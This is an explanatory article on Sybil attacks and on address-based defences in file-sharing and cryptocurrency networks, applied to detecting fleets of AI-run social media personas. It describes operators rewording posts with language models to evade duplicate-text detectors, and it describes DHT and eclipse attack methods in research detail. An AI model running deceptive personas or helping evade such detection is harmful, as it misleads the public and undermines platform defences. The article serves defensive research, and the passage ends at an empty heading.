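# Detecting fleets of AI-run accounts by their network connections, and what peer-to-peer Sybil defences can teach

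## Sybil attacks, network addresses and AI-run accounts

A Sybil attack is an attempt by one party to gain influence over a system by posing as many independent participants. Each false participant is called a Sybil. The target can be anything that depends on the number of participants or on their independence, such as an online vote, a seller's rating, a file stored on several strangers' computers in case one fails, or a reader's impression of a comment thread where forty people agree. The name comes from research on peer-to-peer networks, where computers connect directly to one another and nobody checks who joins. Social media platforms have long faced a version of the problem in bot networks, and now face a newer one in accounts that post AI-written text.

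The attack is possible because identities are so easy to create. Most systems identify participants by names that exist only inside the system, called overlay identifiers, such as a node ID, a public key or an account handle. An ordinary laptop can generate a million public keys in minutes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a recent example. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents per person. Moltbook is open about its members being AI agents, so the ratio doesn't prove deception, but it shows how far the number of accounts can exceed the number of people.

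### Douceur's argument

In 2002 the Microsoft researcher John Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* that a large system without a trusted authority cannot in practice stop one party from posing as many. He distinguished entities, the actual parties with their resources, from identities, the names those parties present. A participant who meets strangers over a network sees only identities. Douceur's model favours the defender by assuming that every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and cryptography works, so a defence that fails in the model will do no better on the real internet.

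Without an authority, a participant can learn about strangers by testing them or by asking others. In a test, two strangers can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within the same minute, or each storing a large block of data that will not compress. If an attacker has ρ times the resources of the weakest participant that the system wants to admit, the attacker can pass as ρ participants. For example, if a puzzle is easy enough for an old phone, a server with 500 times the phone's power can pass as 500 phones. The tests must also run simultaneously, or the attacker can reuse the same resources to pass any number of tests in turn. Storage is a partial exception because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the data, but the disk space that holds the data is then unavailable for other uses.

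Relying on existing members to vouch for newcomers works no better. If the system admits anyone vouched for by *q* accepted members, an attacker who gets *q* Sybils accepted can then add as many more as it likes. Even a weak attacker can get multiple identities accepted if honest members test newcomers at different times, because it can present a different identity to each group of *q* members. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, a single low-powered machine could get 100 identities accepted.

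Under Douceur's argument, Sybils can still be kept within bounds if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at the same moment, and the number of participants who must vouch for an identity exceeds the number of bad participants in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic at scale, and it is hard to disagree. The proofs are very short and rest mostly on the fact that some people own far more computers than others. They rule out a guarantee against Sybils, but leave open whether a defender can make Sybils hard enough to create that few attackers bother.

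Douceur noted that some systems appear to do without an authority but in fact depend on one. The storage network CFS, for example, named each node partly by a hash of its IP address. This works as a defence only because addresses are allocated through a system with ICANN at the top. Douceur warned designers to keep such a dependence in mind, since an unrelated change to how addresses are allocated could remove the protection.

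Douceur's argument mostly applies to social media platforms, even though they have a central operator. The authority he had in mind vouches that every identity belongs to a different entity, and a company can't do that by asking new users for an email address. Such a company is closer to CFS, because it relies on whoever issues email accounts, phone numbers and network addresses.

### Addresses, ranges and networks

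An IP address is a number that, unlike an account handle, tells other machines where to send their replies. In version 4 of the protocol, IPv4, it has 32 bits, and people write it as four numbers from 0 to 255, such as 203.0.113.7. Anyone can put a false source address on an outgoing message, but the reply goes to that false address, so an attacker cannot ordinarily log in to a website from an address where it receives nothing. IPv4 also allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and registries had allocated 3.687 billion of them by the end of 2025, according to *IP addresses through 2025* (2026) from APNIC, the registry for the Asia-Pacific region.

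An address range such as 203.0.113.0/24 contains the 256 addresses that share its first 24 bits, from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255. A /16 fixes only the first 16 bits, so it contains 65,536 addresses. Neighbouring addresses often have the same holder, so a defender may prefer to count ranges rather than single addresses. Ranges are in turn grouped into autonomous systems. An autonomous system is a network under one operator, such as an internet provider or cloud company, that announces its own ranges to the rest of the internet. APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) listed 77,844 autonomous systems on 31 January 2026. They vary greatly in size, and one of Amazon's, AS16509, announced about 157 million addresses at the end of 2025.

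The number of participants a rule counts depends on the network unit it uses. Someone who rents 1,000 servers from one cloud company might appear at 1,000 addresses, in a few dozen /24 ranges and in a single autonomous system. That person would count as 1,000 participants by address but only one by autonomous system. Counting by autonomous system would also treat the several million customers of a national broadband provider as one participant.

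An address doesn't necessarily belong to one person, either. APNIC estimates that about 30 billion devices share some 3 billion publicly announced IPv4 addresses. They do this through network address translation (NAT), in which the devices behind a router share its public address and the router uses port numbers to tell their connections apart. A family's ten devices therefore all appear at one address. With carrier-grade NAT, the internet provider does the same for many customers, so two strangers on the same mobile network can reach a website from the same address.

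IPv6, the newer version of the protocol, has the opposite problem, because providers give a customer a whole range of addresses at once. IPv6 addresses have 128 bits, and the range sizes that Žorž, Steffann and colleagues (2017) discuss for customers in *Best Current Operational Practice for Operators* include /56 and /48. Even a /64, the usual size of one local network, contains about 18 billion billion addresses, over four billion times as many as the whole of IPv4, and a /56 contains 256 networks of that size. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users who connect over IPv6 passed half for the first time on 28 March 2026, at 50.10 per cent. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a lower worldwide figure of 42 per cent, probably because APNIC weights each economy by its number of internet users.

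Counting single IPv6 addresses is almost useless to a defender, because one household could use a new address for every account it opens. Douceur's example of an unrelated change was the privacy extensions to IPv6, only a proposal in 2002, which let a device make up part of its own address and keep changing it. He saw that they would undo much of the central allocation on which CFS relied. Address ranges are still scarce, but a defender who counts them has to guess how large a range each provider gives to one customer.

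### When an attack pays

If Sybils can't be ruled out, we can study how much they cost an attacker. *Quantifying Resistance to the Sybil Attack* (Margolin and Levine, 2008) proposes a test based on a critical value for each system and goal. An attack is worthwhile only if the value of the goal, divided by the cost of one identity, exceeds this critical value. In the simplest case, where the attacker needs a fixed number of Sybils and gains nothing from having fewer, the critical value is that number.

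In an invented example, a forum ranks posts by votes, 900 honest members vote, and an attacker who casts a quarter of all votes can push a post to the top. Reaching a share τ of the votes against *N* honest voters takes τ*N*/(1 − τ) Sybils, here 0.25 × 900 / 0.75 = 300. The critical value is therefore 300, meaning the attack is profitable only if the top position is worth more than 300 times the cost of an account. If the position is worth $60 to the attacker and an account costs 10 cents, the ratio is 60 / 0.10 = 600, and the attack costs $30 and leaves a profit of $30. If the forum can raise the cost of an account to 25 cents, the ratio falls to 240 and the attacker would spend $75 to win $60.

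The weakness of such a calculation is that it assumes the attacker pays separately for everything each identity needs. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identity Amortization* that one phone number or one address can often serve several identities, which spreads its cost. Suppose that 20 of the 25 cents in the example go on a separate network address, and that the forum tolerates four accounts per address. The 300 accounts then need only 75 addresses, which cost $15, and everything else costs another $15. With prices unchanged, the cost per account falls back to 10 cents and the attack is profitable again.

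Maleki and colleagues did this calculation for Google accounts that require a phone number, using prices that Thomas and colleagues had gathered in 2013 and 2014. A verification code good for one account cost 14 cents. A SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents and could serve at least five accounts. A defender who assumed one number per account would have overestimated the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3, depending on the SIM price. The dollar amounts are too old to use now, and the factors change with the prices, but the findings about remedies are more durable. When SIM cards cost 42 cents, raising the price of verification codes hurt only honest people who needed one account, because the attacker was buying SIM cards. A limit of three accounts per number restored the attacker's intended cost, at no extra cost to honest people with one account. The calculation leaves out the burden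 on people who legitimately keep several accounts on one number. That burden would be greater if the limit applied to network addresses, because strangers share them.

The defender wants a costly signal, meaning evidence that an honest participant can give cheaply but an attacker can give many times over only at great expense. An honest user gets one network address free with an internet subscription, but an attacker who wants a thousand separate addresses has to pay for them, and estimates of the price vary widely.

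### From copied posts to AI personas

An AI persona is a social media account that presents itself as a person and gets most of its posts and replies from an AI model. A fleet is a set of accounts that one operator runs and presents as unrelated people. Meta calls it coordinated inauthentic behaviour when such accounts work together to mislead people with false identities.

Fleets are much older than AI personas. According to *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026), early bots were easy to spot by their bare profiles, repeated messages and obvious patterns of activity. Operations that wanted more convincing accounts had to hire people, which was expensive and seems not to have achieved much. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material, and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout.

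In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) compare such swarms with that campaign. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memory, coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need very little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. A copy-and-paste botnet gains visibility by repeating a fixed script on a schedule. In a swarm, one operator could run thousands of accounts, each of which can have its own biography, slang and posting rhythm, and can answer whoever replies to it.

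Much of this describes what could happen. The article is a policy argument by 22 researchers, who aim to distinguish documented trends from projections and present the harms to democracy as possibilities. A fleet can also be a problem without meeting the whole definition. In many current campaigns, according to *On Capturing the Narrative*, AI produces the material in bulk and human operators choose, edit and post it. The important feature for detection is that the accounts look scattered when inspected one at a time, while the coordination exists only at the level of the whole group. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation study of influence campaigns, also highlights this feature.

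### What varied text does to detection

The standard way to find a fleet is to look for accounts that are too similar to be explained by chance, such as those that post the same sentence, share the same link or act in the same minute. An operator can avoid repeating sentences at almost no cost by using a language model to word each post differently.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, measured how much that matters. They collected over a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran, then added fictional campaigns written by a language model, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to a campaign. They scored several detectors on a scale where 1 means that every campaign channel ranks above every genuine one and 0.5 is no better than chance. A detector of identical text scored 1 against copied posts, but only 0.36 to 0.53 when each channel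 posted its own rewording.

A detector that compares meanings did far better. It found every campaign in which each channel pushed the message four times a day, even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It struggled when each channel pushed a vaguer theme only once a day. The ten channels it ranked most suspicious then included, on average, at most one campaign channel, and a threshold low enough to catch 80 per cent of the hardest campaign also flagged about 17 per cent of the genuine channels, many of them aggregators that relay the same news agencies. The tests used broadcast channels and invented campaigns, so the figures will not carry over directly to personal accounts on X or Facebook, though the general pattern probably will.

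There is also evidence that content still helps to identify AI-run accounts. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined profile details, the sequence of each account's posts and replies, and the output of two AI-text detectors, and classified accounts with 98.46 and 97.50 per cent accuracy on two public collections of AI-driven bots. The test material partly explains these results, because one collection dates from 2023 and the other comes from a simulation. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work from 2019 to 2024 and found accuracies above 98 per cent, but also studies in which up to 29.6 per cent of AI-enhanced bots went undetected. Even a low error rate is a problem at scale, because a detector that wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest users will flag 20,000 in every million. Human readers are not a reliable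 fallback, as *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites an accuracy of 50 to 52 per cent for people trying to recognise AI text.

A more basic problem is that knowing a model wrote a post is little help in working out whether the same operator runs other accounts. Plenty of honest people write with AI, for instance to post in a language they speak badly, which Schroeder and colleagues count as a benign use. Ordinary use of AI may even make fleets harder to detect. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced the real channels with simulated ones written by a single model, the innocent channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, and every detector failed. Real platforms are far less uniform than that, but they may be moving in that direction.

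### Why the connection is a candidate

Each time a persona visits a platform, the platform receives connection metadata, which is information other than the content, chiefly the IP address, network operator, timing and device traits. If someone runs 1,000 personas from one office line, the platform records 1,000 supposedly unrelated users at a single IP address, however different their writing is. To make the personas look like 1,000 households, the person running them needs 1,000 household connections or has to rent them from a residential proxy, a service that sends a customer's traffic through other people's home or mobile lines.

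Some parts of this metadata are easier to vary than others, and timing is very easy. In the Telegram experiment, a detector of synchronised posting scored 0.95 or more when campaign channels posted within five minutes of one another, but about 0.5 when they spread their posts over six hours. Addresses are more promising because an operator cannot make them up and has to get them from someone who holds them. Using them fits the aim that Schroeder and colleagues set for technical defences, which is to make attacks costlier and more complicated, since they do not expect such defences to prevent attacks. Addresses can still mislead in both directions. Strangers behind the same carrier-grade NAT can share an address, and one customer of a proxy service can run accounts whose addresses are on different continents.

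Peer-to-peer networks have relied on addresses in this way for two decades, with mixed results, and platforms have used them too. The cases can be compared by what is scarce and who can observe it. The scarce resource might be a single address, a /24, a presence in many autonomous systems, or months of steady use from the same place, and it can change when prices fall or networks adopt IPv6. In a peer-to-peer network, every node sees the addresses of the nodes that connect to it, but no node sees the whole network. A platform sees the address behind every login. An outside researcher who suspects that one operator runs forty commenter accounts can see their handles, posts and posting times, but not their addresses.

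## Limits on nodes per address range in file-sharing networks

Users of a file-sharing network download files from one another, so they need to find out who has a file. Many networks once kept that information on central servers, and legal action against a server could cut its users off. Later networks moved it to a distributed hash table (DHT), an index spread across thousands or millions of users' computers, called nodes. Anyone can join and take charge of part of the index, which makes it an obvious target for Sybils. Developers of KAD, BitTorrent and IPFS have each tried to protect their index with a rule about IP addresses.

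### How an attacker surrounds a file

A DHT gives every node and every file an ID from the same range of numbers, and the nodes whose IDs are nearest to a file's ID keep the list of who has that file. All three networks measure nearness by comparing IDs bit by bit, and the earlier the first difference comes, the farther apart the IDs are. Real IDs have 128 bits or more, but in a four-bit example, a file with the ID 0110 is very near node 0111, farther from node 0010 and farther still from node 1110.

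*BitTorrent's Mainline DHT Security Assessment* (Timpanaro, Cholez and colleagues, 2011) gives a simple example. Peer 9 has a file to share. It searches for the node nearest to the file's ID, peer 52, and leaves a record there. Peer 75 wants the file, makes the same search, and learns from peer 52 that peer 9 has it. In each search, the peer asks the nearest nodes it knows for nodes that are nearer still, and repeats this until it can get no closer. In practice, several nodes, usually 8 in BitTorrent and 20 in IPFS, hold each record in case some go offline.

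This works well if IDs are random, because nobody can then choose which files their node indexes. In BitTorrent's original design, however, each node chooses its own ID. *DHT security*, a post from the developers of the BitTorrent library libtorrent, explains that an attacker can therefore pick an ID close to a particular file's and tell everyone who asks that the file doesn't exist. The attacker can also give out a victim's address as a source of the file, and tens of thousands of clients will then try to connect to the victim.

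Timpanaro and colleagues tried this on the live network. Eighteen Sybils placed near a new episode of a television series received over a million requests from more than 91,000 IP addresses in almost 20 hours. With 20 Sybils near a popular film, an ordinary client received over 90 per cent of its responses from Sybils.

IPFS, a storage network for decentralised websites and apps, computes each node's ID from its public key. An attacker can't choose an ID directly, but can keep generating keys until enough of the resulting IDs fall near the target file. An eight-core desktop computer needed an hour and a half to find 20 such IDs, according to Cholez, Ignat and De Moura Netto (2024), in *Hardening of P2P networks' stack against the Sybil attack*. Expelling the Sybils would not help for long, because a malicious node can easily rejoin an open network under a new identity, as Patel, Biswas and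 colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks*.

### KAD: a cap on each address and each /24

KAD is the DHT behind the file-sharing programs eMule and aMule. Each client keeps a routing table, a list of contacts from which it starts its searches. According to eMuleBB's design note *Kad SafeKad*, a client admits to this table at most one node ID per public IP address and ten per /24. The note also reports that the same kind of limit was still in eMuleBB's code in May 2026.

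A single machine with one address gets one place in a client's table, however many IDs it creates. To get 20 places, an attacker needs 20 addresses in at least two /24 ranges. Each client counts only its own contacts, so the limits do not directly restrict the number of Sybils in the whole network.

In *Evaluation of Sybil Attacks Protection Schemes in KAD* (2009), Cholez, Chrisment and Festor tested the address limit together with two other protections, one against floods of messages and one that verified identities. They adapted an attack to several clients with different levels of protection. The protections weakened the Sybil attacks that earlier researchers had launched, but a distributed attack with limited resources could still control a small part of the network. Timpanaro and colleagues, three of whom had worked on that evaluation, later wrote that the protections were highly effective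 against an attack from a single machine. An attacker with public addresses in several subnetworks could get past them, though having to obtain those addresses made the attack harder.

The small, targeted attack survived, probably because surrounding one file takes only a couple of dozen nodes, and plenty of people can get that many addresses. Timpanaro and colleagues got theirs from PlanetLab, a shared network of research computers. They used several machines because they expected that a basic limit per address could easily stop an attack from a single machine.

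The caps also turn away honest users. The eMuleBB note calls the limit of one node per address too blunt now that so many honest users share addresses behind carrier-grade NAT. Rejecting their nodes also leaves each client with less varied contacts, which harms its searches. The note proposes that clients prefer contacts at different addresses without requiring them. A second node at a known address would start on probation if it used a different port and behaved steadily, and would gain normal standing after enough verified exchanges. Clients would ban nodes only for strong signs of abuse, such as repeatedly changing ID.

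### BitTorrent: an ID computed from the address

*DHT Security extension* (Norberg, 2014), a proposal better known as BEP 42, restricts where in the ID space each node can sit but doesn't limit how many nodes an address range may hold. The first 21 bits of a node's ID must match a hash of its IP address and a number from 0 to 7 that the node picks at random. Other nodes see its address when they communicate with it, so they can check the match. They still answer a node that fails the check, but they don't rely on it to store records, and they ignore its replies when deciding whether a search is complete.

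This is close to the scheme in CFS, the storage network that Douceur used as an example of hidden dependence on an authority. Norberg saw two problems with simply hashing the address. Everyone behind the same NAT would have to share one ID, which is why the formula includes the random number. An attacker's control over the ID space would also grow in direct proportion to the number of addresses it held. The formula therefore discards some bits of the address before hashing it, more from the front than from the back. All 256 addresses in a /24 count as different. A /16 has 256 times as many addresses, but only 64 times as many count as different.

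The first 21 bits of an ID can take 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, values, and a single address can produce at most eight of them. Only about one address in 262,000 can therefore match the first 21 bits of a given file's ID. The holder of a /24 can produce at most 2,048 of the values, or 0.1 per cent, and the holder of a /16 about 6 per cent. An attacker who wants to block a particular file needs the right addresses, and buying more from the same range may not help. The rule is weaker against an attacker who doesn't mind which file they block. Out of 1,000 popular files, the holder of a /24 could expect to match about one.

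For IPv6 the formula ignores the second half of the address, so all the addresses in a /64 count as one. This deals with a household that uses a new address for every identity, but not with a customer whose provider assigns many /64s. A customer with a /56 has 256 /64s and so can reach as many beginnings as the holder of an IPv4 /24. A customer with a /48 can reach up to 12.5 per cent of all beginnings, twice as many as the holder of an IPv4 /16.

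BEP 42 doesn't limit how many nodes can run at one suitable address, so it works best alongside a cap like KAD's. It also depends on clients adopting it. The document is still marked as a draft, and Norberg wanted clients not to enforce the rule during a transition period, for which he set no end date.

### IPFS: a strict rule in the wrong place

IPFS adopted its address rule in response to an attack that filled a victim's routing table with Sybils, cutting the victim off from honest nodes. Since then, the main IPFS program has accepted at most three nodes from the same /16 into its table, and at most two of them into any one bucket, the part of the table for nodes at a similar distance. This is far stricter than KAD's rule, under which up to 2,560 nodes could in principle come from one /16. An attacker who wants 30 places in an IPFS table needs addresses in at least ten /16 ranges.

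The rule covers only the routing table. During a search, a client also finds nodes outside its table and will contact any number of them at the same address. Cholez and colleagues ran 20 Sybils at a single address and made their own test file unreachable in all 23 attempts. With 27 Sybils at 27 addresses, they succeeded in 19 of 23, so separate addresses gave no advantage. An attacker could surround a file with one computer, one address and the time to generate keys.

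Cholez and colleagues recommend that each search consider only one node per /16 address range, so 20 Sybils would need addresses in 20 different ranges. Bitcoin and Ethereum software also uses address ranges when choosing peers.

### A test that looks only at IDs

Researchers have also tried to find Sybils from their IDs alone. Honest nodes have random IDs, so researchers can predict how many will be near any file. In a network of *N* nodes, about *N*/2ˣ share the first *x* bits of a file's ID. Timpanaro and colleagues estimated that BitTorrent's DHT had 4.2 million users on average, so about four should share the first 20 bits of any given file's ID. The expected number sharing the first 30 bits is 0.004, so a node that close is very suspicious.

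*Efficient DHT attack mitigation through peers' ID distribution* (2010) developed this idea into a test for KAD. A client finds the nodes nearest to a file and works out the share *q*(*x*) of them that have exactly *x* leading bits in common with it. It then compares these shares with the expected ones, *p*(*x*), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *q*(*x*) ln(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*))

*D* is zero if the observed proportions match the expected ones exactly, and it grows as they diverge. In an IPFS network of 13,239 nodes, for example, about 4 per cent of the 20 nodes nearest to a file should share exactly 13 bits with it. If a crude attacker puts 20 Sybils at that distance, *D* is ln(1/0.04), about 3.2.

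The version for IPFS raises an alarm when *D* exceeds 0.94. Its designers calibrated that threshold to give a false positive rate of 4.4 per cent and a false negative rate of 0.81 per cent, according to *Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in IPFS DHT* (de Moura Netto, Cholez and Ignat, 2025). After an alarm, the publisher sends its record to every node in a region wide enough to contain about 20 honest ones. A false alarm does little harm because the publisher only contacts about 73 extra nodes.

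The low false negative rate applies only to the kind of attack used to calibrate the test. Honest neighbourhoods vary by chance, so the threshold has to be above the typical value of *D*. De Moura Netto and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this gap. When they checked 100 random IDs with no attack under way, 83 per cent scored below 0.7 and 11 per cent exceeded the threshold. On average, they could fill 14 of the 20 nearest places with Sybils without being detected. Their Sybils also gave false answers that made searches stop early, so the remaining honest nodes often had no chance to reply.

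They then ran 70 Sybils from one machine against five of their own files on the live network. By the end of the second day, almost half of attempts to find the files failed, and the failure rate levelled off at about 80 per cent from the tenth day. The attack took time to build because routing tables favour long-standing contacts, so the Sybils had to wait for places in them.

The attack succeeded because an attacker can generate IDs freely, run the test's calculation on them in advance and discard any that would look suspicious. BEP 42's formula is also public, but an attacker who gets an unsuitable result has to find another address before trying again.

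The replacement defence, SR-DHT-Store, protects records without trying to detect Sybils. When a node publishes a record, it estimates the distance within which 20 nodes would lie if all IDs were random, and sends the record to every node it finds within that distance. Sybils can add themselves to the recipients but can no longer push honest nodes off the list. An established node contacts about 44 nodes per publication, compared with 50 under the older defence when there is no alarm and 115 when there is.

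With SR-DHT-Store alone, clients under the new attack found the files in only 28 per cent of searches, compared with 18 per cent under the older defence, because Sybils could still end a search early. De Moura Netto and colleagues therefore protected the searches too. Requiring full sets of answers from 5 nodes before a search could end raised the success rate to 88 per cent, and requiring them from 20 nodes raised it to 100 per cent. Running three searches that shared no nodes also achieved 100 per cent, but used about two and a half times the usual resources.

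The last figures come from 25 searches each, so a failure rate of several per cent could have gone undetected. The Sybils were also the same ones as before and hadn't been adapted to the new defences. De Moura Netto and colleagues also suggested limiting each search to one node per address or per range. They didn't test this because they expected it to make attacks harder without stopping them.

### The botnet objection

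Mohaisen and Kim (2013) were much more dismissive of address tests in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*. They concluded that botnets make it "quite certain" that defences are "useless" if they rely on scattered addresses being hard to get. A botnet is a group of hijacked computers under one controller, and these can be spread across many autonomous systems. An attacker without a botnet can get a similar spread by renting household addresses.

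This is largely right about caps and small attacks. A botnet of a few dozen machines could easily have addresses in 20 different /16 ranges, which would satisfy both KAD's caps and the stricter rule Cholez and colleagues want for IPFS searches. Caps still help against larger attacks, because they tie the number of Sybils a client will accept to the number of machines in the botnet.

BEP 42 protects better against an attacker with scattered addresses, because those addresses may not allow IDs close to the target file's. A botnet of 10,000 machines at random addresses would have about a 4 per cent chance of including one that could match the first 21 bits of a given file's ID. This protection is weaker in smaller networks. Norberg estimated that BitTorrent had about 8.4 million nodes, so an attacker had to match about 20 bits to get among the eight nearest. In a network of 13,000 nodes like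 IPFS, matching about nine bits is enough to get among the nearest 20, and roughly one address in 64 could do that under the same formula.

Mohaisen and Kim also report the opposing view, that a test of resources is a minimal defence meant to make attacks harder. They reply that a few Sybils are often enough to do serious damage. In the anonymity network Tor, for instance, an attacker needs only two nodes on a user's route to link the user to a destination. That is a good reason not to rely on address tests alone, but calling them "useless" still seems too strong. A rule that covers searches would force an attacker to use a botnet or a supplier of addresses to make a file on IPFS unreachable, which anyone with a desktop computer could otherwise do in an evening. For most people, blocking a single file is probably not worth that trouble, though a government censor or a well-funded company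 might still pay to do it.

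## How Bitcoin and Ethereum choose peers from different address ranges

An attacker who wants to block a file on a file-sharing network surrounds the file's ID with Sybils. In cryptocurrency networks such as Bitcoin and Ethereum, every full node keeps a copy of the same ledger, the blockchain, so there are no separate files to block. An attacker there instead tries to take over every connection between a node and the rest of the network. Both networks now limit this with rules about addresses, though Ethereum's developers added theirs only after researchers showed in 2018 how few resources an attack needed without them.

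### Why Bitcoin doesn't count votes by address

Bitcoin nodes sometimes receive conflicting versions of the ledger, for instance when someone tries to spend the same coins twice, and they need a rule for choosing one. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Nakamoto, considered giving each IP address one vote but rejected the idea in *Bitcoin* (2008), because anyone who could get hold of many addresses could subvert the result. Bitcoin uses proof of work instead. Adding a block of payments to the ledger requires solving a hard puzzle, and nodes accept the version with the most work behind it. Someone with one computer therefore gains no extra influence over the choice by holding a million addresses.

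But proof of work can only decide between versions that a node has received. A node connected only to an attacker will accept the attacker's version because it has no other version to compare it with. A node's peers therefore matter, even though they don't vote on which version is correct.

A node needs only one honest peer to receive the longer chain, and it can check the chain's proof of work itself. An attacker who holds seven of the node's eight connections therefore can't hide that chain, though the same attacker would win a vote among the eight peers. This is why addresses can be useful for choosing peers even if they are far too weak a basis for counting votes.

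### Bitcoin's tables and the 2015 attack

A Bitcoin node makes a few outgoing connections to peers it picks itself, and accepts incoming connections from others. In an eclipse attack, one party takes over all of a node's connections and controls all the information the node receives from the network. A shop could then accept a payment that the rest of the network never records. A miner, someone who runs computers to solve the puzzles that add blocks to the blockchain, could waste work on a branch of the chain that everyone else ignores.

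*Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin's Peer-to-Peer Network* (Heilman, Kendler and colleagues, 2015) described the first eclipse attack on Bitcoin. At the time, a node made eight outgoing connections, no two to the same /16 address range. It drew the addresses from a "tried" table of peers it had connected to before and a "new" table of addresses it had received but not yet connected to. The tried table had 64 buckets with 64 places each. The node assigned each /16 to at most four buckets, using a hash that included the node's own secret value so that an attacker couldn't predict which ones. Even the owner of an entire /16 could fill no more than 4 × 64 = 256 of the table's 4,096 places, or about 6 per cent.

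To fill more of the table, an attacker needs more ranges. With addresses in *s* different /16s, the average share of buckets within reach is

1 − (63/64)⁴ˢ

because some ranges land in the same buckets. For 32 ranges this comes to 87 per cent. Heilman and colleagues calculated that an attacker with 32 blocks of 256 addresses, each block in a different /16, had a better than 85 per cent chance of eclipsing a node whose table was full of fresh, honest addresses. A botnet of 4,600 machines could do the same. Their own live nodes were easier targets, and a botnet of 400 was enough for those.

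The 85 per cent is high because the old software favoured addresses it had seen recently, and an attacker could easily keep its own addresses recent. If a node had instead picked eight addresses at random from a table in which the attacker held 87 per cent, the chance that all eight belonged to the attacker would have been only about 0.87⁸, or a third. The attacker still had to wait for the victim to restart, because a running node kept its existing peers.

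*Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) lists several proposed remedies that Bitcoin's developers adopted. Nodes now choose addresses at random, regardless of age. Each address has one fixed place in a bucket, so offering it repeatedly doesn't give it more chances to displace an honest one. Before a node replaces an old address in the tried table, it tests whether that peer still answers. It also makes short "feeler" connections to untested addresses to build a larger stock of peers known to work. Finally, both tables have four times as many buckets. A /16 range can reach 8 of the 256 tried buckets, so an attacker needs about 64 ranges to reach 87 per cent of them, up from 32 before the change.

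When a Bitcoin node has no free slots and a new peer wants to connect, it also uses address ranges to choose which incoming connection to drop, according to slides by Heilman for Chaincode, a Bitcoin research organisation. The node first protects some connections, including the older half of those still under consideration. Among the rest, it finds the /16 with the most connections and drops the newest connection from that range. An attacker who floods a node from one range therefore mostly displaces their own Sybils.

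### Counting by autonomous system

Bitcoin nodes now make ten outgoing connections, so an attacker needs at least ten addresses in different ranges to take them all, as *Security Analysis of Bitcoin's V2 Transport Protocol* (2026) points out. But the new table alone can hold 65,536 entries, so a node would rarely pick the attacker's addresses if there were only ten.

The /16 rule has a weakness, because a large cloud company owns many /16s. In *Many connections to bitproject.io nodes?* (2025), a discussion among people who monitor the Bitcoin network, one participant noted that a customer of Amazon or another large host can easily get hundreds of addresses across 13 different /16s. The rule would treat that customer as 13 unrelated parties. Spreading the same addresses over 13 autonomous systems is much harder, because the customer would have to deal with 13 network operators or persuade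 a registry to issue numbers for networks with no obvious purpose.

Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin program, can therefore group addresses by autonomous system instead. It needs a map from address ranges to the systems that announce them, which users once had to find or build themselves. fjahr (2023), in *build*, proposed including the map in the program, and kevkevin, in *This week in Bitcoin Core*, reported that developers had merged the last part of the change. The map file takes up about 1.6 megabytes. fjahr left the feature off by default, so it protects only people who turn it on.

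The map also goes out of date as ranges change hands. jurraca, another contributor, compared monthly versions and found that about 5 per cent of addresses had changed between the start of December and the start of April. The plan is to update the map with every release, and *Update embedded asmap to 1788801420* (2026) records a new version in September. Reviewers checked that the file matched the one they had approved earlier. Such checks are worthwhile because whoever compiles the map decides which addresses count as separate, and is therefore a small authority of the kind Douceur warned designers not to overlook.

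How much the autonomous-system rule helps depends on the attacker. The operator in the bitproject.io discussion had twelve /24s spread over several /16s, but only three or four autonomous systems. Someone argued that this was still worrying, because an attacker needs only about as many groups as a node has outgoing connections. Going from four systems to ten would take money and paperwork, but a determined company could do it.

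Counting peers by autonomous system is less of an obstacle to a network operator than to someone who rents servers. An operator that carries traffic for smaller networks can intercept replies on their way to other people's addresses, so it can pose as nodes in autonomous systems it doesn't own. *Time-Dilation Attacks on the Lightning Network* (2020) cites research in which a mid-sized operator of this kind could eclipse most of the reachable Bitcoin nodes without detection. In *ASN-based bucketing of the network nodes* (2019), where developers first considered counting by autonomous system, one of them wanted nodes to count by /16 as well, so that peers would be spread out on both measures.

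### Choosing the range before the address

A Bitcoin node currently picks an address at random and discards it if the node already has a peer in the same group. In *RFC*, the Bitcoin Core developer darosior (2025) proposed that a node first pick a group at random and then an address within it.

Suppose 10,000 honest nodes are spread evenly over 2,000 ranges, and an attacker runs another 10,000 in just 20 ranges. Under the current rule, a node's first pick goes to the attacker half the time, and all ten picks go to the attacker about 0.02 per cent of the time. If nodes pick the range first, the first pick goes to the attacker only 1 per cent of the time, and the chance that all ten do is practically zero. The attacker can no longer improve these odds by renting more servers in the same ranges.

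But the proposal would make a botnet more effective. An attacker with only 1,000 machines, each in a range with no honest nodes, would get 9 per cent of first picks under the current rule and a third under range-first selection. Which rule is better depends on whether the more likely attacker rents servers from a few hosting companies or has access to hijacked machines. The suspected Sybils reported on Bitcoin and Monero have mostly been on rented servers, which favours the proposal for now.

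### Ethereum's reliance on public keys

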